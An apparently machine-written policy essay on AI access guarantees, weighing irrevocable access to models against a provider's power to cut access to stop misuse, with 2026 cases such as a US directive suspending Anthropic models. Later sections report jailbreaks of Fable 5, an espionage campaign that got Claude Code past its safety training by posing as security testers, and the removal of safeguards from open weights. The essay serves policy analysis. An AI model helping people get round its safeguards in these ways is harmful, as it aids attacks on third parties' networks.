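# Irrevocable access versus the ability to stop misuse in AI access guarantees

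## What an AI access guarantee promises and how access can be withdrawn

An AI access guarantee is a commitment that a state will be able to keep using specified AI models or computing power under stated conditions. The state or company that supplies the AI is the provider, and the state that relies on it is the recipient. Usually the recipient accepts limits on the AI it builds, or on what it does with AI, in exchange for access to systems that others have built. So far these bargains exist mostly as proposals. Under any of them, a recipient whose access can be withdrawn may lose it for reasons unrelated to its own conduct, but if nobody can withdraw access, nobody can stop a recipient from using the AI for a forbidden purpose.

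Few states can build the most advanced ("frontier") systems themselves, so a guarantee might appeal to the rest. In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey (2026) write that a country such as Sweden can adopt foreign systems and depend on whichever state controls them, or hold back and risk falling behind economically and militarily. They favour a third option, in which mid-sized economies pool their resources to build frontier models together, though they concede that Europe has only about a tenth of the United States' operational AI computing power. A guarantee would at least make dependence less dangerous for a state that cannot join such a partnership or cannot wait for one.

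### The bargain

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, is the fullest survey of why anyone would offer such access. It finds that some supporters want to speed up growth in poorer countries and some want those countries to control their own technology. Others have geopolitical aims, such as trading access for restraint. Every state may gain if all of them follow common safety rules, but each has a reason to ignore the rules, particularly if it fears that they will hold back its own AI industry. Offering access only to states that adopt the rules gives each state a reason to adopt them.

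The usual precedent for an AI access guarantee is nuclear. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) starts from President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which paired promoting peaceful nuclear technology with efforts to contain its dangers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, likewise treats shared AI resources as a way to draw in states that are not at the frontier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would require more of the leading states. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe applications.

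Dennis and colleagues also warn that wider access gives more people the chance to misuse AI, for instance to develop weapons, and that the harm may cross borders. But they warn too that a recipient that relies on foreign AI for its economy and public services is open to coercion, because the provider can threaten to revoke access unless the recipient adopts a policy it would otherwise refuse. A provider may also renege, and a recipient that had planned around the promised AI could then be worse off than if nobody had promised it anything. The risk of misuse is a reason to keep the power to cut access, but the risk of coercion is a reason to give it up. Some proposals settle this conflict partly through how they define benefit sharing. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, count only access "under conditions of safety" as benefit sharing, and make the non-proliferation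 of dangerous capabilities one of their three pillars.

### Why sharing technology can buy restraint

No court or world government would enforce such a bargain, so it will last only if each side prefers keeping it to breaking it. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) use game theory to work out when that could happen. In their model, two states compete, a leader that knows more about AI and a laggard that knows less. In each period, each state decides whether to pay for research, which may yield a discovery and may also cause an accident that hurts both states. The first state to accumulate enough knowledge reaches "transformative AI", which brings it a lasting benefit and does the other state lasting harm.

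Under the sharing deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older piece of knowledge, so the gap between them stays constant. If either side cheats, the deal ends permanently and both go back to acting in their own interest, which usually means a race.

The deal lasts because sharing knowledge keeps the gap between the leader and the laggard constant, so the laggard can always threaten to resume the race. If the leader paid in money instead, the laggard would fall further behind with every discovery, until racing was hopeless and the leader had no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this will start racing shortly before that point. The leader will foresee that in turn and stop paying even earlier. Each side keeps moving earlier in this way, so the deal fails from the start. Payments can also work, however, if discoveries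 come slowly enough.

In some cases the deal also requires the gap between the leader and the laggard to be the right size. In one worked example with high stakes, the deal holds when the laggard is two discoveries behind. The laggard would rather race if it is only one behind, and the leader would rather not share if the laggard is three or more behind.

Most access guarantees, however, would let a state use AI without teaching it how to build AI. Stafford and Trager mention this kind of access only in a footnote to their discussion of payments, as another way the leader might compensate the laggard, and they do not model it. The problem with payments seems to apply here too. A state that rents AI and gives up its own research becomes less able to return to the race, and its ability to return gave the provider a reason to keep its promise. Strong rented models might help the state restart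 its research, but a provider that broke its promise would withdraw those models at the same time.

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in exchange for a right to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and nine have them. Stafford and Trager attribute this partly to the treaty's bargain and partly to alliance guarantees. They also acknowledge studies finding that states that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons.

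### Five forms of access

How far a provider can withdraw access depends on what it hands over. A trained AI model consists of weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. The table lists five forms of access, from easiest to hardest to withdraw. The withdrawal speeds are rough judgements based on how each form works.

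| Form of access | Who can stop it | How fast | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service: the model runs on the provider's computers | The company that runs it, or a government with authority over that company | Hours or less | Past outputs |
| Remote computing power | The cloud company, its government, or the state where the data centre stands | Hours or less | Any models and data it copied out in time |
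| Chips in the recipient's country | Nobody outside, for ordinary chips already delivered; exporting states can block replacements | Years, as chips fail or fall behind | The chips, and any model it can run on them |
| Encrypted weights on controlled hardware | Whoever holds the keys or can disable the device; nobody, if the design truly leaves out that power | At once, at a set date, or never, depending on the design | A file it cannot use elsewhere, unless it breaks the protection |
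| Plain weights | Nobody | Never | The model itself, but no claim to later versions |

A hosted service gives the provider the most control. Developers can limit how far users modify a model and enforce rules on its use, so a provider may be able to block a forbidden request without ending access. A full cutoff can be abrupt and affect more users than intended. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recounts that a US directive in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models led the company to suspend the models for everyone. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey call Europe's access to such models "revocable at that government's discretion".

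With remote computing power, the recipient chooses what to run but the provider can still withdraw the machines, which Dennis and colleagues see as an advantage of cloud computing for the provider. They add that cloud companies could classify customers' workloads to check that nobody is training a high-risk model. The data centre's location matters as much as its ownership. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, suggest that the United States could place many of its own chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promises. A recipient that hosted a provider's chips would have similar leverage over the provider.

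If the chips are on the recipient's own soil, the provider cannot turn them off unless the manufacturer built in a way to do so. Otherwise, it can only restrict future supply. That control is considerable because single companies dominate steps such as advanced chip design and making lithography machines. But it works slowly, and a recipient with a stock of chips could keep misusing AI for years.

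Encrypted weights on controlled hardware are meant to let the recipient run a model but not copy or alter it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with a second processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, which would enforce agreed rules on what the chip does. Such hardware could carry a licence that lapses unless renewed, or it could prevent outsiders from intervening. Patell and Guest note that the technology may still need several years of development.

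The protected system could fail by leaking a model or by letting one bloc restrict another bloc's chips. To get a model out, an attacker may need to compromise only one device. Aarne and Petrie propose, among other checks, taking apart a random one in every thousand finished devices. If somebody slipped 1,000 doctored devices into production, this would have about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of catching at least one, but the chance of catching a single doctored device is only 0.1 per cent. A deliberate flaw hidden in the licensing mechanism might also let one bloc restrict another's chips. One remedy Aarne and Petrie consider is to fit each device with two processors, one from each bloc, and lock it whenever the two disagree. That prevents either bloc from secretly loosening the rules, but it would seem to let either one shut the device down by making its own processor disagree.

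Plain weights are the only form of access in the table that is irrevocable whatever the design, meaning that no outside party has the practical means to withdraw it. Handing them over also removes most of the protection inside the model, because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and, as Patell and Guest point out, anyone who holds the weights can cheaply undo that training. The provider still keeps some influence because it can decline to hand over the next model, and this influence is greater the sooner the old model becomes obsolete.

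In every row, the recipient keeps what the AI has already produced. Patell and Guest raise this point about technologies that a powerful AI helps to invent, which a state could keep exploiting without the AI. A weapon design or a working cyberattack would also remain usable after the cutoff, so even a provider that can end access instantly may do so too late.

### The commitment problem on both sides

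Patell and Guest call a commitment credible when the other side believes that the state will uphold it. They write about a US promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other states' survival, but their analysis also fits access well. A state can tie its hands, so that breaking the promise would harm it, for example by damaging its reputation. A treaty that forbids the provider from cutting off access works this way. A state can also give what they call a foreclosure guarantee, which makes breaking the promise difficult or impossible, as when the provider hands over plain weights and can no longer cut off access.

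While the provider can cut off access, the recipient has reason to doubt the provider's promise never to do so wrongly, because keeping that promise depends on the provider's future choices. Giving up the ability to cut off access removes this doubt, but the provider then has a similar reason to doubt the recipient's promise never to misuse the AI, which depends on the recipient's future choices.

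Both get worse over time. Patell and Guest describe a power shift problem, in which a penalty that looks heavy today may look trivial to a state that AI has since made much stronger. They also describe a type shift problem, in which the people who made a promise leave office or change their aims. A provider that pulls far ahead has less to fear from a recipient's anger. A recipient with a moderate government today may have a different one in ten years, and the new government would inherit the weights.

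Research on coercion describes a closely similar problem. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that a threat works only if the target also believes that compliance will spare it. Pauly, in *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion to the book *The Art of Coercion*, uses the term "assurance dilemma" for the way that strengthening a threat undermines the coercer's promise not to punish a target that complies. A faster and more complete cutoff of AI access deters misuse better, and for the same reason makes it harder for a well-behaved recipient to rely on that access.

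Agreement is still possible. States sign treaties without certainty, and Patell and Guest argue that raising the other side's confidence may be enough even where full reassurance is impossible. A provider with paying customers abroad also has a commercial reason not to frighten them. But a design that removes all of one side's doubt will normally leave the other side fully exposed.

### Wrongful cutoff and unstopped misuse

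Designs for access guarantees can therefore fail by allowing wrongful cutoffs or unstopped misuse. A cutoff is wrongful if it is made for reasons unrelated to the recipient's conduct, such as a trade dispute, or because of a mistaken finding that the recipient broke the rules. Unstopped misuse is forbidden use that continues because nobody can end it or nobody acts in time.

Simple arithmetic shows why reducing one tends to increase the other. Suppose a decision-maker thinks there is a probability *p* that a recipient is misusing the AI. Let *M* be the harm that a timely cutoff would prevent if the suspicion is right, and *W* the harm that it would do if the suspicion is wrong. Cutting access makes sense when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, that is, when *p* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *M*). If *M* is nine times *W*, the threshold is 10 per cent, and nine out of ten recipients cut off at that threshold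 would be innocent. Better evidence eases the trade-off, and so does a milder response than a full cutoff, which lowers *W*.

It also matters who does this sum, because a wrongful cutoff falls mainly on the recipient's hospitals, firms and ministries, while misuse may well fall on the provider. A provider acting alone will tend to count *W* too low and cut off access too readily, even in good faith, and a recipient with a veto would err the other way. If the parties give the decision to a body that neither controls, they also need to decide whether access continues or stops when that body cannot agree. That default determines whether a deadlock risks continued misuse or a wrongful cutoff.

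### Misuse and breach

A recipient can violate an agreement in two ways, and a cutoff affects each differently. Misuse means using the supplied AI for a forbidden purpose, such as a cyberattack. A cutoff stops this directly by taking away the tool, though the recipient may still have whatever it has already extracted from it. Breach means breaking some other term, such as the promise not to train a forbidden model. A state that secretly trains one on its own chips can continue after it loses access to anyone else's AI. The cutoff can only punish that state, and the hope is that the threat of losing access deters states from breaching in the first place.

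This kind of punishment can backfire. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader punishes secret research by ending the deal, which also removes the laggard's reason to hold back. They test a version in which the leader learns of the laggard's research only if an accident reveals it. The deal still holds in some cases, such as when transformative AI is far off or accidents are very damaging, because the laggard then gains too little from cheating. In other cases the laggard would gain enough to cheat, and the leader, expecting this, never agrees to share.

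Whether the provider can stop a recipient from training a forbidden model depends on whose machines the recipient uses. If the recipient trains the model on computing power that the provider supplied, that is misuse, and the provider can halt the training run by cutting off access. If the recipient moves the run to its own data centre, the provider can only penalise it.

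## The case for access that nobody can withdraw

A state that accepts an access guarantee and gives up its own AI programme becomes easier to coerce each year the bargain lasts. In the first year, losing access might end a few pilot projects. Ten years later, tax offices and hospitals may run on foreign models, the staff who once did that work may have retired, and the country's AI researchers may have moved abroad. The provider's power grows because the recipient keeps its side of the deal, even though the provider does nothing hostile. Recipients therefore have reason to want access that nobody can withdraw.

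### The hold-up problem

Economists call this the hold-up problem. Klein, Crawford and Alchian described it in 1978, in an article on why firms buy their suppliers instead of signing contracts with them. Once a firm has spent money on something that is valuable only while it deals with one particular partner, that partner can demand better terms, because the firm would lose most of its investment by walking away. The most the partner can extract is the difference between what the investment is worth with that partner and what it is worth otherwise.

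Suppose a state spends 100 on rebuilding its public services around a provider's models. The services are worth 160 to the state while access lasts but only 20 if access ends, because little of the work carries over to another system. Before spending the money, the state can refuse a bad deal without losing anything. Afterwards, the provider can demand concessions worth up to 140 by threatening to end access. If the two sides settle halfway, the state concedes 70 and ends up with 160 − 70 − 100 = −10. A state that foresees this will not build the services, so the surplus of 60 they would have created is lost and the provider never gets the customer.

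Besides money, the concessions could be a vote at the United Nations or a change in trade policy, the kind of coercion that Dennis and colleagues warn about. Firms that fear a hold-up can write a long contract and sue if the partner breaks it, or they can merge with the partner. But no court could force a foreign government to restore a recipient's access, and the recipient is unlikely to be able to buy a frontier AI company. Its fallback also gets worse each year it goes without a research programme, which lets the provider extract more.

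Competition between providers weakens the argument. A recipient that can move its services from an American model to a Chinese one within weeks has little to fear from either supplier. But moving is often slow. The Council on Foreign Relations describes countries that want some control over their AI but remain tied to American technology by decades of earlier choices. An international agreement enforced jointly by the United States and China, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, could also remove the competition, and a recipient that fell out with the coalition might then lose both suppliers at once.

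### Governments that control the hubs

The party that withdraws access may be a government rather than the company that signed the contract. Farrell and Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) explains how governments came to have this power. Networks such as international payments tend to concentrate around a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining where the others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub, and domestic institutions able to use that authority, can monitor what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out of it (the "chokepoint effect"). One of the paper's main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian messaging system that banks use to send each other payment instructions. The US Treasury drew intelligence from SWIFT's data after 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

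American AI and cloud companies are hubs of this kind. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) sets out the US government's legal powers over them. Under sanctions law, the Treasury can forbid American firms from dealing with a named person or organisation. Under export control law, the Commerce Department can bar the supply of technology based on its destination, its use or the user's nationality. Either way, the company has to comply, regardless of its contracts.

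Chavez calls such cutoffs rare, but some have had large effects. After the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, he reportedly lost access to a Microsoft-hosted email account. Microsoft first told the UK Parliament that the court had made the decision, but corrected that testimony after reports that it had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose the whole service. In February 2026 the US Treasury only proposed to exclude a Swiss bank, MBaer, from the US financial system. MBaer, which was already appealing a Swiss order to revoke its licence, dropped the appeal the next day and went into liquidation.

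American cloud companies have tried to reassure foreign customers. Microsoft, for example, has promised to contest any order to suspend its European operations and to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use. Chavez argues that such measures can slow a cutoff and make it harder to hide, but cannot prevent one. Only the US government can promise not to use its own powers, and it usually makes such promises in forms that a later administration can cancel. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on his first day back in office, while the statutes that authorise cutoffs stay in force until Congress repeals them.

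### The suspension of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5, the version for general use, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Three days later, the US government issued an export control directive covering both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend all access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

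Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, although the directive did not require it to cut off Americans. It did so because the directive took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Its older models stayed available.

The government cited national security, but Anthropic says the letter gave no details. The concern was that hostile users could "jailbreak" Fable 5 by wording their requests to get around its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration code, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese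 series with open weights. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if the result is right, attackers could still get elsewhere almost everything the cutoff denied them.

Access came back in stages. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that on 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts these at more than 100 companies and federal agencies, all in the United States. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, but foreign partners in the Mythos programme were still waiting for access. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also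 blocked more harmless coding requests. The company also promised the US government earlier access to new models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing.

For foreign users, this cutoff was wrongful in the sense that matters for access guarantees, even if the security concern was sound. The US government feared what an unknown attacker might do, so it withdrew the models from allies and ordinary customers who had done nothing wrong. These users had no agreed way to contest the decision, and the government and an American company settled the terms for restoring access between themselves.

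The damage was limited because the models were three days old and few organisations can have come to depend on them. The same order would have done far more damage if a country's benefits system had been running on the model for five years. Hendrix (2026) notes in *The AI Sovereignty Problem, from Brussels to Bengaluru* that *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario by a group of AI researchers, had projected a cutoff of this kind for 2029. The real cutoff came within days of the scenario's publication.

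### What governments asked for and what they received

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the directive. President Emmanuel Macron welcomed American recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist". According to Newsday (2026), he warned that US AI companies could lose value if they switched access off like a light, and promised more money for French AI as insurance. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, a guest at the summit, asked for access, arguing that democratic nations need such models to protect their critical information infrastructure, according to the English text published by the Embassy of India, Kathmandu. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, appealed to mutual interest, noting that European and American financial systems are interconnected (The National, 2026).

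Delegates discussed an exemption from the ban with Lutnick on the sidelines of the G7 summit. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reports that the scheme would have covered a limited number of "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies. The summit's joint statement promised closer coordination and asked officials to study the effects of frontier AI on finance and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The access scheme was still under discussion when the leaders left.

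The European Union tried again later in June, when it joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance to build AI supply chains without China. Roberto Viola, the EU official who went to Washington to sign, made guarantees of future access to American chips and models his first request. He did not get them, according to Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank. The United States had been willing to give other assurances. France had dropped its objections to joining after hearing informally that members would not have to copy American export controls on chips.

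India reports more success. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at its technology ministry, raised the "kill switch" at a Pax Silica summit in Washington. Krishnan told Seth (2026), in *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands*, that American officials had said that "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off". Krishnan added, "I think that was an assurance." Fable 5 was still unavailable in India on the day of that interview. The promise would be hard to rely on in a dispute because it was oral, was made during a cutoff, and has been described only by India. India has particular reason to notice this because it once lost the American fuel supply for its Tarapur nuclear power station.

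In a cable of 16 July, Secretary of State Marco Rubio instructed American diplomats around the world to deny that any such switch existed. Reuters saw the cable, and The Jerusalem Post's *Rubio tells diplomats to push back on tech 'kill switch' talk* describes it. Diplomats were to say that the government had no "magic button", and that pausing narrow uses of a technology or asking for 30 days of testing before release did not amount to a kill switch. The cable did not mention the June directive. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, had said that Europe could not keep building on "access that can be switched off overnight by a foreign government".

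Rubio's cable also repeated an earlier sales pitch, that American companies can build large, independent AI infrastructure for other countries. Kratsios (2026) had made it for the White House in February, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*: "They build it; it's yours." A country may own a data centre built this way, but owning it would not have kept Fable 5 running on 12 June, because the buyer of a data centre does not receive the weights of the models it rents.

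In the firmest public promise that Chavez identifies, the Trump administration has told the United Arab Emirates that it will keep receiving American chips as long as it follows agreed security rules. Officials called this promise "ironclad" in spring 2026. As in an access guarantee, the recipient accepts limits and the provider promises supply. The promise is not law, but Chavez suggests that breaking it would still hurt the United States diplomatically because it was made so publicly, which gives it some force.

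Since then, the United States has treated other partners less consistently. In July it was still deciding which NATO allies could use the models with the strongest cyber capabilities, according to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute until US officials had tested them. The institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before that model launched in June, but this time Anthropic withheld its new model, Mythos 5.1. The White House reversed the policy in October after lobbying by a British minister, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

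Britain, one of the United States' closest allies, lost access twice in four months and regained it through lobbying. The rules behind these decisions were still unpublished in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found it unclear whether the rules prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments at all. Four months after the June directive, no ally had a published, binding promise that access would not be withdrawn again.

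### Would a provider hurt itself by cutting access?

Reiners thinks that Europeans misread the June episode and that the government was reacting hastily to a reported jailbreak with the only legal tool it had. If Washington wanted to coerce its allies, it could do so without forcing some of its most profitable companies to turn away customers. Tech Policy Press also considers a deliberate cutoff of Europe a remote possibility. Trade and investment between the two sides came to 1.6 trillion euros in 2023, and even hinting at a cutoff could damage the relationship and the position of American technology in Europe.

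This is a good reply to the fear of blackmail, at least for a customer as large as the EU, because a threat that would badly hurt the country making it is hard to believe. It is a weaker reply to the fear of losing access, because a recipient's hospital would be cut off whether the United States acted from malice or from haste. On Reiners' own account, the United States did not set out to coerce anyone in June, yet it cut off the whole world and accepted the cost to its own industry.

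The reply is also weaker for small recipients. An American government that cut off the EU would lose a huge market, but cutting off a country of five million people would cost it very little. The American government can also target a single institution, as it did with the International Criminal Court's prosecutor. States without an AI industry of their own are the most likely to sign an access guarantee, and many of them are small, so the provider's self-interest gives them the least protection.

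Reiners nevertheless recommends that the United States guarantee access, because the fear affects policy even if it is exaggerated, and it pushes Europeans towards suppliers outside American control, including Chinese companies that publish their weights. Reiners's guarantee would be a political commitment, which a later administration could break. Chavez would go further and write limits on cutoffs into deals and eventually into statute, but would still let Washington cut off a partner for listed offences such as stealing model weights. Both proposals aim to make a provider's promise more reliable, but neither would remove the provider's ability to break it.

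### When the recipient was the Pentagon

The US government was itself worried about relying on an AI supplier in 2026. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Department of Defense in July 2025. It wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026), and negotiations failed.

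In response, the government did far more than change supplier. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", ordered every federal agency to permanently stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists these measures and calls the record offered to justify them "slim".

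Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal powers, and the rulings conflict. In late August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company, though she accepted that the department may choose its own suppliers (Washington Technology, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, DC, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other power, so the department may keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Anthropic said it was considering further review (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

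The majority's reasoning is close to the argument that foreign recipients make. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform tasks the department considered necessary and covered by the contract. Government lawyers in the California case had argued that AI models are too large and opaque for the department to inspect the way it would inspect hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The department was thus worried that a supplier could change the product after delivery in ways the customer might not detect.

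If the world's most powerful military finds that risk unacceptable in a company under its own country's laws, a smaller state has more reason to worry about a company under foreign laws. The department could also punish the supplier or turn to other American developers, remedies that most recipients lack. Even with those options and a very large budget, leaving took months. Its chief technology officer said in June that it was about two-thirds of the way through replacing Anthropic's technology, according to MeriTalk. It meant to finish by 30 September, seven months after the first order, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic*.

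The comparison is limited because Anthropic never cut off the department's access and stated its conditions openly. Many people would also think a responsible provider should be able to enforce a ban on autonomous weapons. The dispute supports the recipients' claim that a supplier's continuing control is a burden, but it also shows a supplier using that control to prevent what it saw as misuse.

### Open weights as an irrevocable guarantee

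Publishing a model's weights removes that control entirely, because the developer can neither recall a downloaded copy nor quietly alter it. This also addresses part of the Pentagon's worry, but not all of it, because a recipient still cannot interpret the weights well enough to be sure that the developer left no hidden flaw.

The ICT4Peace Foundation, a Geneva organisation that works on technology and conflict, includes open models in a proposed international bargain. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) proposes that states accept binding rules on a narrow set of extreme dangers, such as losing control of advanced AI or using it for biological weapons. Stauffacher argues that states outside the frontier will refuse if the rules look like a way for the leading states to keep their advantage, so the same agreement must also provide access. Stauffacher wants that access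 to come early and with funding, because many countries in the global South believe that the nuclear powers delivered too little of the peaceful technology they promised in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

On this view, most states could get much of what they need by adapting open models to their own languages, laws and health systems, at a fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. Development banks would pay for open models as public infrastructure, and neighbouring states would share computing facilities. Stauffacher's example is Apertus, a Swiss model whose makers published its weights, training data and methods. China also releases several leading models with open weights, so a recipient does not have to depend on a single bloc.

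Stauffacher also argues for local control because access can be lost without anyone deciding to withdraw it. In June 2026, attacks on data centres in the Gulf caused outages in banking, payments and transport in neighbouring states that had no part in the conflict. A copy of a model on a recipient's own machines would protect against this kind of loss too, as long as those machines were somewhere safer.

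An open model can protect a recipient without matching the frontier. In the earlier example, the state's services were worth 160 with the provider's models and 20 without them, so the provider could demand up to 140. If an open model could keep the services worth 120, the provider could demand at most 40. If they settled halfway, the state would pay 20 and have 40 left after its investment of 100, so the investment would be worth making. With these numbers, any fallback worth more than 40 would be enough. A related proposal from the International Center for Law & Economics is for Europe to negotiate access to the best foreign models while building enough computing capacity at home to run "good enough" ones.

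The recipients' case may be strongest when they ask for irrevocable access to only some models. A provider could keep its newest model behind a hosted service and still give the recipient a permanent copy of an older one. A cutoff would then make the recipient's services worse without stopping them, so a threat to cut access would be much less effective.

Open weights still leave a recipient dependent on others for replacement chips and newer models. Chavez points out that even a European-owned service may rely on American software and updates.

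The models that recipients want most may also be the ones least likely to be released under an agreement. Modi asked for frontier models to defend Indian networks, and the models best at finding software flaws are also the best at helping attackers. Stauffacher's binding rules would apply to any system above a threshold of computing power and capability, whether its weights were open or closed. Open weights would then secure access to ordinary AI, while the most powerful systems would remain subject to control. Even below that threshold, anyone can obtain a published model, including people who intend to misuse it, and no one can take it back from them.

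## The case for keeping the power to cut access

A provider that gives irrevocable access has to predict correctly how the recipient will behave for as long as the model stays useful, including under governments that have not yet taken office. Providers have three separate arguments for refusing. First, a cutoff can stop harm that is already happening. Second, the prospect of losing access gives the recipient a reason to keep its other promises. Third, a provider that can never take a model back will share less, or share only weaker models.

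### Stopping an operation under way

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that somebody was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people picked the targets and approved the main steps. The attackers got around the model's training by posing as staff of a security firm running defensive tests.

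Over the next ten days, Anthropic traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and alerted the victims and the authorities. If the group had run a copy of the weights on its own machines, Anthropic would have had no accounts to ban, and it probably would not have known about the campaign, because it found the attackers through their use of its service.

The case is less reassuring about speed. Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, so the time from first misuse to detection is unknown. It says only that the attackers avoided detection long enough to launch the campaign, and that their sustained activity eventually led to their detection. The ten days after detection were also long compared with the pace of the attack. Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness in one example, and two to six hours to copy and sort a database in another. There is also evidence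 that the group gave other teams lasting access to some networks, which no ban could reverse. The bans ended Claude's part in the campaign and may have spared some of the remaining targets, though Anthropic does not estimate how many.

Anthropic responded to misuse by banning accounts rather than cutting off a whole country. A provider that can identify the users responsible can stop them while leaving the recipient's hospitals connected. This is harder when the recipient's government is behind the misuse, because it can keep opening accounts under new names until the provider must either tolerate the operation or cut everyone off.

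### Why nobody can recall released weights

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can copy them and pass them on. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, a developer that publishes the weights permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, improve the safeguards as people find holes in them, control who uses the model, or withdraw it.

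The only safeguards left are those the developer trained into the model, and anyone with the weights can often undo these easily. AISI found that these safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open models. Some models have hardly any. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks and risky biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

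Users can also weaken a model's safety training by accident when they adapt it, and standard tests often miss the change, according to research cited in *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels. This complicates access guarantees, because Stauffacher recommends that recipients adapt open models to local languages, laws and health systems.

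Legal terms are a poor substitute for the power to cut access. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open models, and Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway. Researchers are trying to build stronger protection into the weights. Özcan and colleagues describe defensive layers that resist removal, encryption that lets only approved users modify a model, and "unlearning", which aims to erase dangerous knowledge while keeping the rest. They consider all three promising but early-stage.

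Even good safeguards built into an open model would have to hold for years without repair. Closed models have weak safeguards too, as the espionage campaign showed, but their developers can respond. After the suspension of June 2026, Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable 5 and applied it to every user at once. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version, but cannot make people stop using the old one.

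### Deciding before release what nobody can undo after it

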